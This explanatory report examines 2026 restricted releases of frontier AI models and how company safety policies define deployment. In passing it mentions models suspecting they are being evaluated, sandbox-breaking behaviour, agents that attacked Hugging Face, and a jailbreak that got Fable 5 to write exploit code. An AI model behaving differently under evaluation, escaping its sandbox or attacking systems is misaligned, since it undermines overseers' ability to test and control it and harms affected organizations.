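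Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by April 7, much as agencies had used Claude Gov before its announcement. The partners included Google, a competitor of Anthropic, so a developer can approve a rival for access. If A were one of B's 50 vetted firms, it would know about the program but might not know who the other 49 were.

The program roughly quadrupled in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the addition of about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported a new total of about 200 and said Anthropic declined to name the new organizations.

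Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools eventually. A program of that size would have more customers than many products on general sale. If A and B agreed to allow vetted partners but did not limit how many, B could comply and still supply most of the firms that A hoped to sign as customers.

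### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Anyone who planned around that statement would have expected a longer wait for a general release.

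Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of harm. At launch, when they flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this happened with certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and with attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Anthropic set the classifiers to stop some harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

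Anthropic repeated the arrangement with version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on November 9. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, an applicant to one of the company's verification programs, described the two models as identical apart from looser safeguards for vetted people and organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Any user can have Fable, and organizations that do useful security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

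The classifiers still prevent people from using Fable 5.2 for penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weak points), writing attack code and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and says the protection is just as strong.

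Anthropic's benchmark results support its claim that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic product page current in late November, lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific computing tasks. The company attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. It published cybersecurity scores only for Mythos, including an 89.6% success rate at rediscovering 1,829 known vulnerabilities.

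If a pledge uses a capability threshold and A and B measure the underlying model, releasing Fable is a breach. If they measure each version with its safeguards on, Fable might pass and Mythos would probably fail, so B could sell Fable to everybody but would have to keep Mythos from its partners. B could probably also move a customer from Fable to Mythos by changing the customer's account, without delivering anything new.

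### The June 2026 order

On Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

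The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's own partners, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's follow-up tests, in which weaker models, including some from rivals, found the same flaws and could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it got some support from Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and former security chief at Facebook. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, he said that hardly anyone in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

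The legal grounds were also new. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on rules against supplying the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It treated remote access to a model as a controlled release of technology, although it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export so long as no technology or source code is transferred. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

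On that reading, a foreign firm that only sends prompts to a model in an American data center is receiving an export. If A and B copied this reading, their definition of deployment would be so broad that giving a single remote user access, even one of B's own foreign engineers, would count as supplying the model.

The department eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 returned 19 days after the shutdown, on July 1.

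The less restricted version, Mythos 5, therefore came back first. From June 26 to July 1, selected US organizations could use it while the public had no access to Fable 5. Under a pledge that covered only public release, the model would have counted as withheld for those five days. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over their access.

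### Three restricted stages that ended in public release

OpenAI announced its own restricted release, of GPT-5.6 Sol, on the day that Mythos 5 came back. It said it was limiting access at the request of the Trump administration. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that roughly 20 customers had government approval and that OpenAI had not named any of them. OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that the model might be riskier in combination with other tools.

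It isn't clear how large a part the government played in choosing the partners. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, as having "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which may mean only that it sent officials a list. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. It opened Sol to the public on July 9, after 13 days.

GPT-6 Astra had the shortest restricted stage. On September 3, OpenAI released it first to an undisclosed number of organizations in a program called Daybreak Access. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the delay for everyone else was meant to give businesses time to deal with their vulnerabilities. By the following week, OpenAI was advertising Astra in two of its products and to outside developers. Large organizations that bought through an enterprise contract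 had to switch it on themselves.

Astra's public release did not include all of the model's capabilities. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would keep the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, Axios reported. OpenAI now also has a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

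*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program on September 2 as limited access to Google's cyber defense tools for governments and trusted partners. The first tool was a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Gemini 4 Argon followed on September 30. According to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, Google withheld Argon from the public but gave it to vetted security experts and, voluntarily, to the US government.

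Google switched off the model's cybersecurity restrictions for security experts in the program and, as Inc. Russia noted, for its internal teams. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described the first recipients as a select group within Fairwind. Google counted more than 650 partners in the program at the time, which is only a rough upper limit on how many organizations got Argon at the start.

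Google gave no public release date on September 30, but it opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later, on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The wait for Sol was also 13 days. The page's title described access as "for everyone", but people with free accounts still could not use the model, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Argon was still generally available in the sense used here, because anyone willing to pay could use it. Google also planned to admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, which would continue to offer a version of Argon with special cybersecurity abilities, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

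### The stages compared

The days in the table run from the start of the restricted stage to the day any paying customer could use the model. Mythos 5 has two start dates because Anthropic chose its partners at first, but after the shutdown the government had to approve them.

| Model and start | Organizations | Who chose them | Safeguards for partners | Days until public release | Position in December 2026 |
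|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | About 50, then about 200 from June 2 | Anthropic | Vetting and security requirements, in place of the filters a public release would need | None; Fable 5, a public model of the same class, came 63 days later | Never public; Anthropic has since brought out three newer Mythos models |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 9 and again June 26 | A small number, not published | Anthropic; from June 26 the US government approved them | Fewer than in Fable 5 | None for this version; Fable 5 was public from June 9, apart from the 19-day shutdown | Never public; vetted organizations can apply for version 5.2 |
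| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 | Roughly 20, unnamed | The US government approved them | Strengthened for this release | 13 | Public; newer Sol versions have followed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | "A limited set" | OpenAI | Strongest cyber functions only for a small group of testers | About a week at most | Public; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 30 | A select group from more than 650 Fairwind partners, plus the US government | Google | Cyber restrictions off for vetted defenders | 13 | Public for paying users; the special cyber version remains in Fairwind |

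For Sol, Astra and Argon, the restricted stage was a short delay before an ordinary launch. A six-month pledge between A and B would have ruled out those launches regardless of the parties' views on early access. The Mythos models are a harder case because partners have had them for eight months and Anthropic has not announced a date for releasing the same version to the public.

### Who chooses the partners, and on what terms

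Anthropic chose its 150 new Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The standard is sensible for a defensive program, but Anthropic applied it privately, and a security company that it passed over had no obvious way to appeal. Axios observed that access to the best models now affects which security firms can compete. A bank left out of a program might similarly complain that access gives JPMorganChase a competitive advantage.

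Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight governing the choice.

Anthropic has since moved from inviting partners toward letting them apply. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for reduced filters, and divided it into three tiers. Glasswing's members moved into the tier called Specialized Access. The program covers Mythos 5.1 and later models as well as the less powerful Opus and Sonnet lines, so security teams can use the same application to get either a public model with fewer filters or a model that isn't available to the public.

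The published terms cover security and who may use the account. Fairwind partners may give access only to approved teams and may not resell or share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Anthropic by default keeps Mythos customers' prompts and answers for its usual 30 days. Some approved security teams that already had zero data retention may keep it with Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic introduces a system that runs its checks inside the customer's own infrastructure.

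Governments are also becoming favored customers. In November Google announced that Japan's national cybersecurity office and Digital Agency, along with banks and operators of critical infrastructure, would have priority access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a security version of a newer Gemini model. unwire.hk's *Google 防禦 AI 優先供日本政府 銀行及重要基建可率先使用* (2026) cautioned that this was a right to go first and that Google had given no start dates or full list of participants. A Japanese bank could therefore have been promised access in November without yet having the model.

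### People outside the approved group

Anthropic itself lets people outside its vetted group benefit from Mythos. Since August 21, customers on its Claude Enterprise plan have been able to run Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws, on Mythos 5. The product now runs on Mythos 5.2, and customers do not have to belong to the Cyber Verification Program. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot talk to the model.

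Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model, and that a product returning only a patch or a security alert gives users much less opportunity to do so. The company is also working with security firms that will build Mythos into the tools they sell. The argument seems sound for preventing misuse, provided that the products do prevent direct access to the model, but limiting access in this way does nothing to ease the race between developers.

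The number of users could also grow without B adding any partners. Suppose one of B's 50 vetted firms runs B's model behind a security service that it sells to 5,000 companies. Those companies would depend on a model that B has promised not to deploy, though B would still have only 50 customers. Google's ban on sharing Fairwind access appears to rule out this arrangement for its partners, while Anthropic encourages it.

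Jailbreaks are another possible route around a restricted program. Amazon's researchers got the public Fable 5 to do something that its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic maintains that they reached only routine defensive work and none of the abilities specific to Mythos. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Others may still get further. When the restricted and public versions share a model, anyone who defeats the filters can use the restricted abilities, a risk that B avoids by keeping a model entirely in-house.

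### When testing becomes use

Developers often describe these programs as tests. Anthropic's product page *Claude Project Glasswing* calls Mythos Preview a "gated research preview", and Google wanted feedback from Argon's testers before it released the model widely. But the partners used the models for their own work from the start, and Anthropic had already set the price that Glasswing partners would pay once their credits ran out. A pledge that permits evaluation access therefore does not necessarily permit these programs.

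Wiz, a security company owned by Google, used Argon during the restricted stage in a free program that protects critical infrastructure. Google says the model found a flaw in medical software used by hospitals around the world, which had exposed patients' personal data and which earlier models had missed. The work produced useful evidence about Argon's abilities, but it was also a service to outside organizations, performed with an unreleased model. Because Wiz is part of Google, B could even call the work internal deployment.

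Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is a similar case. It has worked with Anthropic all year, and one of its engineers reported that Mythos 5.2 found bugs at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1 in successive scans of the browser. The scans served as a test because they compared two models on the same task, but Mozilla also wanted to find the bugs.

Software companies may also get a model early for commercial reasons. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, said it was adding GPT-6 Astra to the product on launch day and that the model had already done well on its internal benchmark, so it must have had some access before then. The company was both testing Astra and preparing a product for sale.

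There is a reasonable safety argument for mixing testing and use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behavior in ordinary use harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a developer learns more by watching it do real tasks for real customers. Doing that with fifty cooperative firms is safer than doing it on the open internet. A strict line between testing and use would deprive B of some of its best evidence.

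Government testing can also be hard to distinguish from use. After the June order, Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and offered them a significant amount of computing power for "testing and research". That research could easily include work the agencies needed done anyway.

The simplest way to separate testing from use would probably be to look at what happens to the model's output. A tester reports its findings to the developer or the public and has no further use for the output, while a user ships the patch, sells the product or acts on the analysis. By that standard, the Glasswing partners were users from their first weeks, even though they also reported back, and the UK institute's simulated attacks with Astra were testing. A and B could add a time limit and a cap on computing, since an evaluation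 seldom needs to run every day for months.

### The interruption of British testing

Even access for testing alone depended on the US government. In late September the Trump administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the newest versions of their models to the UK AI Security Institute while US officials reviewed the arrangement. The administration reportedly restored access in October, partly under pressure from Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. This account comes from Aliyeva's *US shared secret AI tech with Britain*, which relies on other media reports, so it is only moderately good evidence.

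The evidence that the testing resumed is better. Help Net Security lists the institute among those that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release on November 9, along with Frontier Design and METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. This does not confirm the September instruction, but it means that any interruption was short, at least for Anthropic's models.

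Two American companies that named the British institute as their independent tester could suddenly lose it through a decision neither of them made. If this happened to A and B, the institute could no longer check whether the version B was supplying to its partners was under the agreed threshold, and B would not have broken any promise. The companies could turn to CAISI, which has already tested Fable's safeguards. But CAISI is part of the department that issued the June order, and the US government may be one of B's customers.

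## Whether company safety policies count selected customers as deployment

If A and B wanted a ready-made definition of deployment, they would probably turn first to the safety policies that frontier developers have published. In these policies, a company lists the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and the protections it intends to have in place before it goes further. The companies use "deploy" and "release" throughout but seldom define either word. They also revise the policies often, so a close reading may not stay accurate for long. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

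### Public and internal models in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing how its models could contribute to a catastrophe and explaining whether their benefits justify the risk. Each report must cover "all publicly deployed models" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic decides that its risks "significantly exceed" those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic runs for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

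The policy defines neither "publicly deployed" nor "internally deployed". Read literally, these terms exclude a model that B supplies only to an intelligence agency, since the public cannot get it and the agency is not part of B. Neither term seems to cover Claude Gov.

The gap is narrower in practice because a developer's own staff normally use a model before any customer does. For example, Anthropic's engineers worked with Claude Mythos Preview before the Glasswing partners had it. A strong model in restricted deployment will therefore often also count as internally deployed.

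Even then, the rule for internal models covers only risks from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and from automated research. Anthropic's policy also has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, but meeting those does not require a Risk Report to cover an internal model. Suppose B's model were unusually good at designing a pathogen and ordinary at everything else. B would have to report on it if the public could use it, but not if only an agency and B's own staff could.

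The same gap appears in the rules for updates between reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it "publicly" deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Supplying a new model to fifty firms does not by itself trigger either requirement.

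### The case for a broader reading

There is some evidence that Anthropic meant deployment to include supplying selected customers. The update notes on its policy website describe the Risk Reports as covering "all our deployed models", without the word "publicly" (Anthropic, 2026). The policy also mentions AI systems "deployed within government and other high-stakes settings" as a possible future source of misalignment risk, so it evidently counts supplying a government as deployment.

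Anthropic's conduct supports the same conclusion. On April 7, the day it announced Project Glasswing, it published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, although only selected customers had the model. If only the literal reading applied, giving those customers the model would not have been a reason to write the report.

But the April report is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic was using Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and data generation, and the model may have qualified for the report for that reason alone. The current policy also lets the company add models to a report voluntarily without expanding its commitments.

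Anthropic's April report left out the risks that depended on outside use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasoned that these were low enough to leave aside because the model had not been "deployed for general access". But Anthropic was assessing the danger that a model with broad access inside a powerful organization might tamper with that organization's systems or decisions, and Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, all powerful organizations, had the model. The small number of customers does reduce the risk, but that doesn't justify leaving out an estimate.

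The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a claim about catastrophic harm from external usage, which the company considered less likely than harm from internal usage, and a section on the coverage of unreleased models. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists eight ways a model might do serious damage, up from six in April. The two additions are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions within major governments, both places where outside customers work.

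Even so, the August report does not settle how Anthropic would treat a model available only to selected customers. The report mainly covers Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, but Anthropic's system card confirms that it has the same weights as the public Fable 5, so the company could hardly have reported on one without reporting on the other.

Model 2 had no outside customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic used it heavily for coding and other agentic work and did not intend to release it. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Because of the rule on internal models, outsiders learned a good deal about a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. The policy gives them no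 equally clear right to learn about a model that its developer has also given to an agency, unless the developer's internal use of that model is risky enough to report.

### The promise to delay

Reporting on a model is a much lighter duty than withholding it. Anthropic's older promise was close to a no-deploy pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company has put adequate protections in place. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

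Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to hold back only in stated circumstances. It now argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In Appendix A of the current policy it describes three scenarios:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then "delay AI development and deployment" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
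- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.
- **A competitor has a better protection** that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

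Anthropic's promise to delay refers to "deployment" without an adjective. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic writes of both public and internal deployment, so the unqualified word most naturally covers both and everything in between. On that reading, the agency, the bank and the fifty firms would all have to wait, and possibly Anthropic's own staff too. The promise to delay is therefore broader than the duty to report, and it could apply to a model supplied to an agency even if that model never had to appear in a Risk Report.

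The promise is harder to trigger. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. That can happen if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also happen if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as before, plausibly because of the automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

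*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written partly by a bot, quotes a November 10 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

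Zinner thinks both statements can be true, which seems right, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. Together they probably satisfy the first condition of the leading scenario, because the policy counts a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The other condition is much harder to meet. OpenAI and Google were releasing strong models within weeks of Anthropic's in the fall of 2026, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that neither would soon match it.

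Evidence about every competitor's protections would be about as hard to collect. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it often "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies". If a rival had supplied a highly capable model only to an intelligence agency, Anthropic might wrongly believe it was in the lead and delay needlessly.

Some readers doubt that the appendix binds the company. In February, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and pointed out that Anthropic could change it at any time. Anthropic has since revised its threshold for automated research twice, in April and July. The board must approve each change and Anthropic must publish it, which would make a self-serving change visible but would not prevent one. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider"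 pausing in cases the appendix does not list.

### Contracts and redactions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs its Responsible Scaling Policy, must review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" in advance for consistency with the policy. The example supports reading "deployment" to include access for selected customers, because it treats a partnership with a chosen organization as a form of deployment. A large contract with an intelligence agency would presumably get this review.

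The same officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so they would decide whether a partner's model counts as publicly deployed. No outsider can appeal that decision. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic commissions a third party to check compliance about once a year. That check covers procedures but not whether the officer's judgments were sound.

Anthropic can also leave customers' names out of what it publishes. The reasons it lists for redacting a Risk Report include "national security restrictions" and contractual obligations to third parties, and the introduction gives "organizations with whom we work" as an example of a sensitive detail. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a short reason, which may be very general.

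Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. It may still withhold information that the law forbids it to share or that it needs to withhold to protect its legal rights. A reviewer without a security clearance might therefore never learn of a classified customer.

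Anthropic has already allowed a review that the policy did not require at the time. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR received a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. This arrangement is reasonable for a review of automated research, but it provides no information about who the customers were.

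A secret customer would probably not appear in a Risk Report, even as a redaction. Anthropic has to disclose redactions, but it does not have to disclose leaving out a model that, on the literal reading, the report need not cover. It also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, many of whom presumably lack security clearances, so it would have a practical reason to leave out a classified deployment.

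Anthropic also has a "frontier compliance framework" that supplements its safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, includes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Internal deployment concerns Anthropic's own staff more than its customers, but this is another case where the scope of a commitment depends on which company document one reads.

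### Lighter safeguards for trusted users

In October 2024 Anthropic revised its deployment standard for ASL-3, the protection level it later applied to its strongest models, and set separate requirements for deployment to selected customers. Systems with general access still had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and "deployments to sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic would instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring.

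This is the clearest statement that Anthropic counts supplying a trusted user as deployment, though one that calls for different safeguards. In the update notes from the same month, Anthropic said it would judge a potential partner by its overall trustworthiness and how beneficial its intended use was, and that careful vetting would compensate for looser filters. Project Glasswing, with its vetted defenders and relaxed cyber safeguards, looks like the same idea on a larger scale. The 2026 policy keeps this approach, since Anthropic's list of standing protections includes access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers.

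Vetting can replace filters if Anthropic can still see enough of what the partner does to notice abuse. It usually can in a vetted-partner program, but not on a classified network, because Claude Gov's monitor sends no prompts or scores to the company. If Anthropic supplied an agency on the 2024 terms, the agency would in effect have to monitor itself.

For A and B, the 2024 wording would be a poor model. It would clearly count all three of B's outside uses as deployment but allow them as long as B had vetted the customers, so it would not stop B from signing the bank as a customer. A might accept this if it cared only about misuse.

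### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI came closer than Anthropic to defining deployment. A footnote in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, described deployment as the range of ways to release a technology to have an effect outside the company. That plainly includes a contract with a government agency. It excludes use of a model by the company's own engineers, which OpenAI would have dealt with under "development".

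Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to every frontier model "that we plan to deploy externally". It also applies to significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they mark a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra, which a rule covering only external deployment would not have required.

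On paper, supplying the agency, the bank or the fifty firms counts as deployment, but the framework does not treat it as a reason to hold a model back. Its listed safeguards against malicious users include trust-based access, which means giving a model only to people the developer has grounds to trust. OpenAI used this safeguard when it kept Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. A company can meet its duty under the framework by choosing its customers well, whereas a strict no-deploy pledge would bar it from supplying anyone.

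The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. "Releases" is again undefined, so if a rival supplied such a system to one government, OpenAI could argue either way about whether this provision applied.

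OpenAI may have changed some of this wording. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a rewrite could narrow or widen what counts as deployment.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, sets "critical capability levels" for its models. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a document arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company's governance body had to approve the safety case before a "general availability deployment". This wording excludes selected customers more clearly than any of the other company texts. B could have supplied the agency, the bank and the firms without asking for approval, because none of those deployments would count as general availability.

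Google DeepMind narrowed the gap when it revised its policy in September 2025. It said it conducts safety case reviews before "external launches", and it extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research. It did not say how many outside users must have access before a deployment counts as a launch.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders in September 2026 and to paying users 13 days later, on October 13. Under the February 2025 wording, its framework would have required approval only by the second date, when the version for sale had its restrictions on. Under the later wording, the September release was probably an external launch, so Google would also have needed a safety case for the defenders. Google may have prepared one anyway, but the framework did not clearly require it.

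### Meta and xAI

Meta built its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 around release, because at the time it published the weights of most of its leading models. The framework sorts models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. If the risk is critical, Meta will stop development. If the risk is high, the instruction is "do not release", and Meta will limit access to a core research team until it has reduced the risk.

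Limiting access to a core research team makes Meta's policy stricter than the word "release" suggests. "Release" by itself could mean only publication, which might allow Meta to give an agency a private copy. The access limit would exclude agencies, banks and even most of Meta's own engineers. Still, Meta judges risk in the proposed "deployment context", so the limit might never apply to a careful customer if Meta decided that a model was too dangerous to publish but safe enough for that customer to use.

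xAI took almost the opposite approach. In its Risk Management Framework of 2025 it describes tiered access to Grok, its family of models, as a way to reduce risk. It suggests that it might offer a future Grok's full functions only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. The agency in B's first case is practically the customer xAI had in mind. If A's rival were xAI, a pledge that borrowed xAI's terms would start from the assumption that governments get the strongest version.

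Meta and xAI wrote these texts before most of their 2026 models existed, and later revisions may differ.

### Promises the companies share

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised internal and external security testing of AI systems "before their release", and public reports on the abilities and limitations of all new significant "public releases". The reporting commitment therefore does not cover models that never become public. The testing commitment might cover a release to selected customers, but the text does not make this clear. The companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, which addresses the risk of theft but not the possibility that a company is already selling access to such a model.

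The strongest shared wording comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several of the company frameworks grew out of these commitments. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them. In the extreme case, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

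The phrase "at all", with no exemption for governments or vetted customers, leaves little room for an undisclosed contract. The sentence also covers development, so B could not get around it by limiting the model to its own staff. It is the best text A and B could copy for a pledge that covers every route to use.

The promise is weak because each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether its protections are enough. If xAI concluded that supplying only government agencies kept the risk below its threshold, the promise would permit the company to do so. The signatories also promised transparency only where it would not increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They may give fuller details to their home governments, but this would provide little outside scrutiny if the home government were the secret customer.

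The reported terms of the White House accord of September 29, 2026 do not address this question, and none of them limits who may have a model. The accord provides for an external auditor, who might examine contracts with agencies and banks if the mandate covered them.

### The texts applied to B's five cases

In the table, "covered" means that the text sets some condition on that use of the model, such as safeguards, a review or a published report. A covered use may still be allowed. The entries are for a model dangerous enough for the text's thresholds to apply, and the row for Anthropic's promise to delay is for cases where one of the first two scenarios holds.

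| Text | 1. Intelligence agency | 2. Bank, own machines | 3. Fifty vetted firms | 4. Government test | 5. Own staff | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports (July 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Covered | Rules name "publicly deployed" and riskier internal models; customers in between fit neither term literally, but Anthropic has reported on one such model |
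| Anthropic, promise to delay (July 2026) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered | "Deployment" stands without "public"; testing may not count as deployment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Applies to external deployment and to significant internal agents; choosing trusted customers can serve as a safeguard |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Covered | "External launches" may not include a few customers; internal use counts only at large scale and for research abilities |
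| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Only a core research team may use a high-risk model, but Meta judges the risk in context |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Foresees full access for trusted parties and governments without a clear rule for it |
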